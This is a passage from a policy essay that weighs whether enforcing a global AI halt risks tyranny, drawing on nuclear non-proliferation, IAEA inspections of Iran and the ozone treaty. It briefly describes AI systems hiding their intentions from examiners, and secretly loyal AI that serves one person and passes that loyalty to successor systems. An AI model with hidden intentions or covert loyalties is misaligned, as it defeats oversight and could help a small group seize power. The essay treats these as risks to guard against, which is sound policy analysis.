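Barnett compares a long halt to abolishing tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would gain from a high minimum tax on capital, but any country that undercuts the others attracts capital from them, so tax havens survive. A country that broke an AI halt might gain far more, perhaps becoming richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Barnett concludes that a long halt would probably require a world government, and possibly wars against countries that refused to join it. He also thinks that much progress in algorithms comes from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping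 it would take worldwide monitoring and a police force that suppressed what most people consider free speech. Hanson likewise thinks that global AI regulation would in effect need a world government, because existing global regulators can mostly just scold or nudge.

David Manheim, who favours an international moratorium, objected in the forum debate that opponents of nuclear non-proliferation could have made the same prediction. States have mostly contained nuclear weapons, he wrote, and no global dictatorship has followed. Another participant, Gerald Monroe, replied that the great powers had built enormous arsenals before they restricted anyone else's. That is good evidence that powerful states will resist a halt, but poor evidence that a halt they did accept would become tyrannical. On the question of tyranny, the nuclear case favours Manheim. The comparison weakens as AI gets cheaper,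 though, because a better algorithm and a few second-hand chips could be enough to build the AI that a halt would ban, but not a nuclear weapon.

In *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the debate, Scott Alexander calls it silly to worry that a halt would lead to world dictatorship. He argues that global treaties fail because states don't sign them or don't keep them, and he expects public support for a ban to disappear once it interferes with people's laptops. Belrose could accept all of this, since she thinks a global halt will probably fail and, separately, that it would be bad if it succeeded. If Alexander is right, a police state is less likely, but his argument relies on public opinion, which restrains elected governments much more than dictatorships.

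He also gives house-building in California as an example of severe restriction without a police state. Ordinary planning rules have come close to stopping it, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without hypercompetent police. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger makes the related point that when one industry stalled, others kept driving economic growth and innovation. Local rules can hold an activity back for decades if it needs large, visible sites, as house-building does and as training the most capable AI does for now. But secret AI training could give a developer much more than a secret house gives its builder, and it could make further secret training cheaper.

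The second step therefore depends on the first. If dangerous AI ever requires only a laptop, the authorities will have to choose between something like Barnett's police state and giving up. Alexander expects them to give up, and thinks even drastic limits on computing power would delay advanced AI only until about 2070.

### Temporary bans that stayed

Barnett sorts past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting law. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. The 2014 US moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous also ended. Bans on human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes remain in place, as does the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, which Barnett traces to a 1958 moratorium. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany suspended operations at some of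 its nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a policy to close them all.

Barnett gives several reasons why an AI halt might become permanent, as some other bans have. If developers have to prove that a system is safe, they may never be able to, because the system might hide its intentions from anyone who examines it. People who fear for their jobs may also want to keep the halt. Chips may keep improving during the halt, so that lifting it would cause a sudden jump in capability, which would look more frightening the longer the halt had lasted. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed expiry date. Bostrom also lists a brief moratorium that becomes a permanent ban among the ways a pause could go wrong.

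These cases are better evidence about bans than about whether bans lead to tyranny. German voters and their parliament could have reversed the nuclear closures at any election, and no secret police emerged to enforce the ban on cloning. The 1958 test moratorium fits Barnett's argument poorly, because it broke down in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and states had to negotiate a treaty two years later. A halt could last too long, and people whom better AI might have cured could suffer greatly, even while the states that maintained it remained free.

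Barnett separately argues that the habits of a global police state might survive the halt that created it. His analogy is Germany, where easterners and westerners had a similar political culture before the country's division, but decades after reunification easterners were still substantially more likely to vote for socialist politicians. The analogy is fair if a halt does create such a state, but it isn't evidence that a halt would. After the debate, Manheim was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant.

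### A tyranny with no outside

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant gave an early version of the argument's last step. He preferred separate states, even at the risk of war between them, to a single power that had absorbed them all. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed a league of free states that would keep the peace without ruling its members.

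Kant is often cited against world government, but he supports only half of this argument, because he expected the despotism to collapse, whereas Belrose fears it would be permanent. Kant's reason for expecting a collapse may also have weakened. A monarch in 1795 had to rely on distant officials he could hardly supervise, while software can now sift recordings from millions of people at once.

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian world government could be permanent. He attributes the end of twentieth-century totalitarian regimes to war and changes of leadership. Nazi Germany lost a war. In the Soviet Union and China, the successors of Stalin and Mao relaxed the system, partly because they could see that other countries were richer and freer. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no successful neighbours. Better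 surveillance would help it find opponents, and longer lifespans could delay the struggle over who rules next.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25% if only one country remained. He admits that these are guesses, but they imply that nearly all of the danger comes from the loss of independent states.

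A halt need not cause that loss. Under a treaty that limits training runs, AI developers cannot avoid the limit by moving abroad, but dissidents can still leave one country for another, and countries keep their own armies, courts and taxes. The last step of the argument applies only if enforcing a halt merges the world's governments or lets one of them dominate the others.

### What the estimates imply

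In the comments under her essay, Belrose estimated a 30–40% chance of tyranny if efforts to enforce a global halt worked. She estimated only a 1–2% risk of existential catastrophe from failed alignment, in which developers fail to make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. In her calculation, tyranny was therefore the main effect of an enforced halt.

The comparison is easy to redo with other numbers. T is the chance of tyranny under a working halt, and M is the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment without one. If the halt removes all of M, and permanent tyranny and extinction are equally bad, a halt is worthwhile when M is greater than T.

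| Tyranny if the halt works (T) | Catastrophe without a halt (M) | Size of T compared with M | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | 1–2% | 15 to 40 times as large | Against a halt |
| 30–40% | 10% | 3 to 4 times as large | Against a halt |
| 5% | 1–2% | 2.5 to 5 times as large | Against a halt |
| 5% | 10% | Half as large | For a halt |

Belrose's conclusion holds under either change alone, but not under both together. Someone who accepts her figure for tyranny would have to put the alignment risk above 30% to favour a halt. That threshold is higher than Alexander's estimate of about a 20% chance that AI will destroy the world, and twice the 15% that Roussel and colleagues took from surveys of AI researchers.

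The result in the last row also depends on how much of the alignment risk the halt removes. If it removes only half, perhaps because developers use the extra time badly, the two sides are equal at 5%. On the other hand, someone who thinks that people might eventually overthrow the tyranny should count it as less bad than extinction. If tyranny is half as bad, Belrose's 30–40% chance of it is equivalent to a 15–20% chance of extinction, and Alexander's 20% would be enough to justify a halt.

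Belrose did not explain how she arrived at her 30–40%. Manheim asked whether she had in mind enforcement by a new body above states, with military powers to monitor and stop chip production, or by an ordinary treaty with inspectors from several parties. She answered that she gave the ordinary treaty some probability, but thought a halt would very likely need global governance, which was the main route to tyranny in her model.

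Caplan's figures show how much depends on her answer. If a halt has a chance g of leading to a single world government, his figures imply a chance of lasting tyranny of 25% × g + 0.1% × (1 − g). With g at 10%, that is about 2.6%. It reaches 5% when g is about 20%, and cannot exceed 25% even if world government is certain. Caplan was estimating something narrower than Belrose was, over a much longer period and without a halt in mind, so the exact results deserve little weight. But an estimate of 30–40% is hard to reach without assuming both that a halt leads to world government and that world government is more dangerous than Caplan thought.

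The alignment figure is as open to dispute as the tyranny figure. Belrose's low estimate rests on her view that researchers can inspect and adjust an AI system far more directly than they can a human brain. Barnett, who is also fairly optimistic, agrees that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and would accept the police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. But he wanted strong evidence first, and in 2023 he didn't find it in the arguments for catastrophe. Much of the dispute about tyranny is therefore about how dangerous AI is.

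### Power in an unrestrained race

The comparison so far leaves out tyranny that could arise without any halt. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a country today needs many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this protection. The report identifies three risk factors:

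- Singular loyalty. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey one person and never resign, leak or disobey an illegal order.
- Secret loyalty. Someone inside a developer could train a system to serve them covertly. If that system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on, and it might eventually reach the army.
- Exclusive access. A small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons while nobody else had anything comparable.

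A race makes these dangers worse. A developer far ahead of its rivals has exclusive access to the most capable AI by default, and a government afraid of losing may hand military tasks to AI before anyone has checked whom it serves. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, argued that AI centralises power by default because it turns money and political power into loyal intelligence more efficiently than hiring people does. He therefore opposed rules that would concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer companies, a conclusion that supporters of a halt may not like.

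Adding this danger can reverse the conclusion. Let R be the chance that a race would end in permanent rule by a small group and that a halt would prevent it. A halt is then worthwhile if M + R is greater than T. If T is 5%, a halt is worthwhile once R is above 3–4%, even using Belrose's alignment figure of 1–2% for M. If T is 30–40%, the threshold for R rises to 28–39%. The reply is therefore strong against someone who thinks a halt carries a modest risk of tyranny, but much weaker against Belrose.

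R also includes only the danger that a halt would remove. A halt that began before any AI system could replace an army would block all three routes while it lasted. But if the enforcers exempted themselves, they alone would have access to the strongest systems, and the law would protect their monopoly. Bostrom warns that a national-security exemption could push AI work from civilian companies into the military, where the public sees less of it, and so raise the risk of a coup.

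Most of the safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* would be useful with or without a halt. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to put rules against assisting coups in model specifications and government contracts, audit systems for hidden loyalties, and secure them against tampering. They also want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no faction has sole access. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no individual can direct enough of it to stage a coup. The report also advises against centralising AI development in a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and recommends safeguards against coups in any such project.

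None of these measures requires a world authority, so they could reduce R without raising T. But they don't slow a race between countries, and a developer under pressure may skip an audit for the same reason it skips six months of testing. Sharing capabilities can also conflict with a halt, which works partly by limiting how many people have them.

### Mandate, surveillance and expiry

Whether a halt endangers freedom more than the race it replaces depends first on its mandate. A ban on training runs above a set number of FLOP gives officials much less discretion than a ban on "dangerous software". *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay whose main concerns include rule by AI or by a small unelected group, accepts some safety restrictions but wants them tailored to specific, measurable risks. Hanson similarly observes that regulation works best against concrete harms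 and worst against vague fears. But the coordinating body will need to lower the compute ceiling as methods improve, and each reduction will subject more people to the restrictions. A body that needs a new vote from its members for each reduction is safer than one that can redefine "dangerous" by itself.

It is easier to measure how much of ordinary life is under observation. Inspectors might watch a few hundred large data centres and the factories that supply them, which is comparable to existing industrial inspection. Or they might read researchers' messages and search homes for chips, which requires the kind of apparatus that a tyrant could turn on political opponents. If enforcement starts with data centres and later demands access to private computers, the enforcing body has become a different institution, even if its treaty still describes the same goal.

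If the enforcers' powers expire automatically, the members who want to keep them must win a vote, rather than the members who want to end them. Suppose that winning takes two-thirds of the members. Slightly more than a third could then end the powers by refusing to renew them, whereas without expiry the same share could keep them in place against the wishes of everyone else. Automatic expiry therefore protects against the indefinite extension that Barnett fears, but it also lets a minority restart the race, perhaps with much better chips than before. Members could reduce that risk by giving the powers different terms, so that the right to search private premises lapsed every year while the inspection of large data centres continued for longer.

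## How nuclear weapons came to be inspected but not jointly owned

Long before anyone proposed an AI halt, governments argued about how much power an enforcer should have. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority that would own every facility capable of producing an atomic bomb. Governments never created it. In 1957, they instead set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an inspectorate that owns no such facilities and has almost no power to punish.

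### Ownership in place of inspection

In January 1946 the US secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to plan the control of atomic energy. The committee relied on a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the first bombs, did most to shape the panel's report.

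The panel concluded that inspection alone would fail. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from its natural level of under 1%. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb, so an inspector would have to work out what its owner intended. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, rivalry between nations made inspection unworkable by itself. The panel therefore wanted nations and their citizens to be legally barred from "intrinsically dangerous" work, which an international authority would do for them. The covering letter in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* explains that Acheson's committee liked how the plan would keep all other research as free as possible.

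Ownership by the authority makes inspection much easier. If only the authority may enrich uranium, an inspector who finds anyone else enriching it has found a breach, whatever the stated purpose.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan based on this report to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In the speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the authority should own or manage all dangerous plants, control the world's uranium, and license and inspect everything else. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would always know more than a government trying to cheat. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world and re-examine the line between dangerous and harmless work as knowledge advanced.

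Baruch added a demand for swift punishment. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France and China could each veto a penalty in the UN Security Council, and he insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted to avoid delay because another country, which would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, might need only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants, or less with secret preparation. As in the AI race, a penalty that followed a long debate might come too late.

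One control agency would have set the limits, checked compliance and run the industry. It was less clear who would be in charge of punishing violations. The UN commission that discussed the plan wrote that no government could veto the agency's work, but according to a footnote in a record held by the National Library of New Zealand, the commission's reports never explained how the agency and the Security Council would relate to each other.

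### Why the Soviet Union refused

Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and penalties were in place. The authority would take over in stages, and one of its first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium. Suppose the transition had been meant to take five years but collapsed in the fourth. The Soviet Union would have disclosed its uranium deposits and delayed its own bomb, while the United States would still have had its weapons and the knowledge of how to make more.

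Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that Gromyko had proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. This would have exposed the United States instead, because the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building any. The Soviet government later offered to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time, but by then the two sides also disagreed about what the controls should cover.

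The voting rules were a further obstacle. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) notes that the authority would have decided by majority vote, and that the majority clearly belonged to the United States. The commission's vote on its first report in December 1946 supports this. It passed ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Without a veto, the Soviet government could always have been outvoted in a body that controlled mines and power plants on Soviet territory.

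Better terms might not have secured an agreement. The introduction to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, in the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949. The United States also continued testing during the talks, exploding two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946.

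An AI agreement would face the same disagreement over who goes first if one country were ahead. The leader would want proof that the others had stopped before it gave up its best systems, and the others would want proof that it had given them up before they stopped. Small simultaneous steps reduce what either side can lose before the agreement is fully carried out.

### The five functions after 1970

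The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, divided among several institutions the functions that Baruch had wanted to concentrate.

| Function | Baruch Plan | NPT system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | The authority decides which activities are dangerous | The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons for now and forbids them to all other members |
| Checking | The authority, mostly by running the plants itself | IAEA inspectors |
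| Judging | Left largely unsettled | The IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states |
| Punishing | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | The Security Council, subject to a veto, or individual states |
| Changing or ending the rule | The authority revises the line between dangerous and harmless work | Amendments need the consent of all five nuclear states, and any member may leave |

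The five are the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Under the treaty, they are expected to pursue disarmament in return for their privilege, according to Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*. Each of the other members accepts inspections under a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

Inspectors mainly do accounting. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, compare the results with the state's records, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. For material that a state could quickly turn into a weapon, it aims to detect a loss within about a month.

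The IAEA's Board can find a state in breach by simple majority, and no member has a veto. The agency's statute then requires the Board to report the breach to the Security Council. Any binding penalty needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) sets out. The veto therefore survived for penalties, where Baruch most wanted to remove it.

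A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty also required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons thus gave up a regular chance to make renewal conditional on progress in disarmament.

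### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites it had declared. During the 1980s it secretly developed equipment to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha, a complex where inspectors were checking other buildings. The inspectors learned how far Iraq had got only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

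The inspectors had been checking that declared material had not gone missing, but Iraq's bomb project relied on activities it had never declared. In 1997 the IAEA's member states responded with the Additional Protocol, under which a state also declares its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from the surroundings. The protocol makes an undeclared programme harder to hide, but states can choose whether to accept it. About 140 have brought it into force. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

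Soon after inspectors arrived in North Korea in 1992, their samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before the three-month notice period ended. After a deal with the United States broke down, it expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The next month it declared that its withdrawal would take effect in a day, since it had already served almost all of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

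Other governments had more than 13 years to respond between the first warning and North Korea's test. Responding was difficult partly because North Korea could shell Seoul if anyone attacked it, and China was unwilling to see its neighbour collapse. The Security Council did not impose broad sanctions until after the test. Better inspectors would have made little difference. A right to leave can also help a state that cheats, as North Korea left with the reactor and expertise it had built up as a member. An AI agreement could require a departing state to hand over or shut down certain computers first, though somebody would have to enforce that too.

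### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Nineteen states voted for the resolution. DW reports that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, eleven states abstained and two did not vote. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) mainly concerns old activities. Inspectors had concluded that three sites were part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material there. Since 2019 Iran had not credibly explained the uranium particles they found at the sites. The Board added that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and supported talks between Iran and the United States.

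Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The finding didn't necessarily cause the attack, since an operation on that scale takes much longer than a day to prepare. Neither the Board nor the Security Council had authorised the bombing.

Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, on the grounds that the agency had failed to condemn the strikes (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2025). That month the Board passed another resolution urging Iran to cooperate fully. Iran then cancelled an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A new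 war began on 28 February 2026, and further strikes hit nuclear facilities.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, after deferring the step three times. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) predicts no action from the Council, because Russia and China opposed the report and both have a veto. A similar report in 2006 led to a series of UN sanctions.

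Those earlier sanctions also show how to get round a veto. When the Council suspended them as part of a 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed that they would return after a complaint from any state still party to the deal, unless it voted within 30 days to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. However, Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are back in force. The procedure took away their veto but could not make them apply the sanctions, so Iran can keep trading with both.

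The dispute over inspections was still unresolved in late November 2026. According to an IAEA report of 13 November, summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other site in the period the report covered. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments pressed Iran again at a Board meeting on 19 November. Iran had not left the treaty, though some members of parliament were considering it, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

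The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, which made it harder for Iran to produce bomb material quickly. But they also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium, so it became harder to know whether Iran was trying to do so. Before June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. A weapon needs roughly 90%, and by the agency's measure this stock would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but that nobody outside Iran knows how much survived in total.

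### Nine nuclear states

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today only nine have them: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991.

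India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so North Korea is the only country to have joined, left and tested a weapon. The treaty isn't the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Bombs are expensive, and many countries that could have built them, such as Germany and Japan, had a promise of protection from the United States. The United States also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Kennedy was warning only of a possibility, and nobody can say how many countries would have built bombs without a treaty. Still, the small number that did supports Manheim's point that states have mostly contained the bomb without a global dictatorship.

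The treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, but the countries that already had them went on building more. The US and Soviet arsenals grew for years after 1970. This makes the comparison less encouraging for an AI halt, because the states that most need restraint in an AI race are the ones that would correspond to the five recognized nuclear states.

### Accountability and the inspectors

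The IAEA answers to its member states through the Board and the budget. The outgoing Board designates 13 members each year, mostly for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all IAEA members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. In practice, the leading nuclear powers therefore have seats every year, though they need other states' support to win a vote. The Board published its resolution of June 2025 and Grossi's reports on the matter, so outsiders can judge its work from at least some of the evidence.

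The United States is the agency's biggest funder, paying about a quarter of its regular budget, which gives it another form of influence. In 1982 it used that influence to hold the agency to account in defence of Israel, which had bombed an Iraqi reactor under agency inspection the year before. After the members' conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, the United States withdrew from the agency's meetings and withheld funds. It returned the following year, with Israel still a member. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports Iran's claim that American threats to cut funding saved Israel from suspension, though Iran is not a neutral source.

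The five recognised nuclear states face much weaker scrutiny. They voluntarily allow the IAEA into some civilian sites, but no inspector checks their progress towards disarmament, and no board can find them in breach of their duty to pursue it. The treaty also sets no deadline. Any amendment needs the approval of all five, so each of them can block a stricter rule.

A state that loses a vote on the Board has few ways to appeal. The standard safeguards agreement sends most disputes to arbitration, but not disputes over a Board finding that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, could therefore argue his case only to the states about to vote on it. In his September speech, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), he said that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material, and that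 a finding of non-compliance needed verifiable evidence of a breach.

In its June 2025 resolution, the Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate and to account for undeclared material. That is a breach of a different obligation, so the finding does not contradict him about the gram. If inspectors had to prove diversion before the Board could act, a state could protect itself by keeping them away from the evidence. But a standard based on cooperation leaves more to the judgement of the voting states, who may be stricter with an enemy than with a friend.

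Najafi also argued that Iran had never suspended its obligations and that attacks had made access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The first claim is hard to reconcile with the law Iran's parliament passed in 2025. In November 2026 the head of Iran's nuclear programme, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, which is a separate objection from whether the sites were safe to enter.

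Iran's fear that inspections help its enemies is more plausible. According to Savage Minds, Iran accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, and argues that demands for access during the war are a way to gather intelligence for further attacks. Iran has not proved the accusation against Grossi, but even an honest report on which buildings survived and where the uranium is would be valuable to an air force. States that sponsor a resolution can read the inspectors' reports and then bomb the sites, and the United States' veto protects both it and its allies from punishment by the Security Council.

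An AI inspectorate would hold similar information about the location, power supply and security of data centres. It could limit the danger by telling member states only its verdict on compliance, but they would then find it harder to check the inspectors' work. A promise by all members not to attack inspected sites would also help, though the great powers would keep it only if they chose to.

### Chips and fissile material

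Proposals to inspect AI often treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Both are physical and hard for a country to make itself. For now, training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Large data centres are at least as hard to hide as an enrichment plant because they consume as much electricity as a city.

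*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an opinion essay by the security researcher Muhammad Amir published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, accepts nuclear arms control as a model for AI rules but not for their enforcement. Amir argues that a bomb programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, while computing power, data, algorithms and talent are spread across the world economy. His main evidence is that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year of tighter American export controls.

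The example is weaker evidence than it looks. A company that can make a phone processor may still be unable to supply huge data centres with competitive AI chips. Export controls are also an attempt by one country to hold another back, so China had a strong reason to evade them. Its incentives would be different under a halt it had accepted because it also feared the danger. Still, SMIC's progress suggests that control over the chip supply will weaken over time, and that an agreement relying on today's few manufacturers may later need China's consent.

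Uranium is easier to inspect than AI chips in other ways too. The amount needed for a bomb has changed little since the 1940s, so the IAEA can use the same standard for decades, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI capability. Power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, and few civilian uses require anything near weapons grade. But a developer can use the same chip to answer customers' questions and, hours later, to train a forbidden model, and can rent it from another continent. Inspectors would have to find out what the chip was computing as well as where it was.

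Cheating with uranium also leaves traces. Inspectors found uranium particles at the Iranian sites many years after the secret programme had ended. A training run leaves no comparable residue on a chip, and its operator can delete the records, so inspectors would need tamper-resistant monitoring during the run.

AI chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because they wear out or become outdated within several years. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a hidden stockpile stays useful more or less forever. A state cut off from new chips gradually loses ground to others, unless a halt has also stopped the others from advancing.

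But the chips matter mainly before training is finished. Inspectors who discover a hidden stock of uranium can seize it before it becomes a bomb, and each additional bomb requires more uranium. A developer that has trained a dangerous model can copy it to other countries within hours, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

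## How the ozone treaty restrained every state without a world regulator

The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, exempts no state in the long run, yet it has no inspectors and no equivalent of the Security Council. The nuclear treaty, by contrast, lets five powerful states keep the weapons it forbids to everyone else.

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy ozone when they reach the upper atmosphere. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, notes that these gases do the same damage wherever they escape. Each country could therefore gain by leaving others to cut their CFC use. Yet in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Scott Barrett described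 participation in the ozone treaty as virtually full and compliance as nearly perfect.

### How the treaty works

The consolidated text of the treaty, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), required developed countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to 25% of the 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year had until 2010.

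Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A further ban covered imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. The trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, allow an exception for a non-member that keeps to the treaty's limits and reports its data as members do.

In 1990 the parties added a fund through which rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of poorer ones, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory. By 2009 the donors had contributed over $2.5 billion. If a developing country cannot meet its limits because the money or technology has not arrived, it can notify the treaty's secretariat, and nobody may start compliance proceedings against it until the parties have considered its case. This gives poorer countries some leverage over the donors.

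A committee of ten member states handles suspected breaches. It asks the government what went wrong and usually agrees a plan to fix it, often with financial help. It can also recommend a warning or the loss of trading rights, but the full meeting of the parties decides. Russia tested this procedure in 1995 by announcing that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other parties offered help and threatened to restrict its trade, though Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), calls the threat more implicit than explicit. Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000, after foreign donors helped pay to close the factories.

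| Function | Who carries it out | Who can restrain or correct them |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | The meeting of the parties | Developed or developing countries, voting as a bloc |
| Checking | Each government reports its own figures to the secretariat | Scientists who measure the gases in the air |
| Judging | The committee advises and the full meeting decides | The full meeting can reject the committee's advice |
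| Punishing | Member states, by restricting trade | The full meeting can grant exemptions |
| Changing or ending the rule | The meeting of the parties | Either bloc can block a change, and a member can leave on a year's notice |

The meeting of the parties takes part in most of these functions, but this does not amount to concentrated authority. The meeting consists of the countries that the rules bind, and they can block its decisions or leave the treaty.

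### Why staying out stopped paying

Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005) starts from the problem that states usually care only about their own interests. No third party can make them keep a treaty, so the treaty has to change what they gain and lose until cooperating is in their interest. Barrett calls such a treaty self-enforcing.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trade ban did this. Suppose a small country's trade in CFCs and products containing them is worth 10 to it, and switching to substitutes costs 2. Its own cuts would barely affect the ozone layer, so it ignores the benefit of making them. Without a trade ban, it stays out of the treaty, because joining costs 2 and it keeps the trade either way.

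Now suppose that members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If members make up a share s of the world market, the country's choices are worth:

- Join: 10s − 2
- Stay out: 10(1 − s)

Joining is at least as good as staying out once members make up 60% of the market. At 90%, joining is worth 7 and staying out is worth 1. If the fund pays the cost of switching, the threshold falls to 50%.

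Each country now wants to join if most others have, much as drivers want to use the same side of the road. The same incentive can keep everyone out if too few countries join at the start. To prevent this, the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986.

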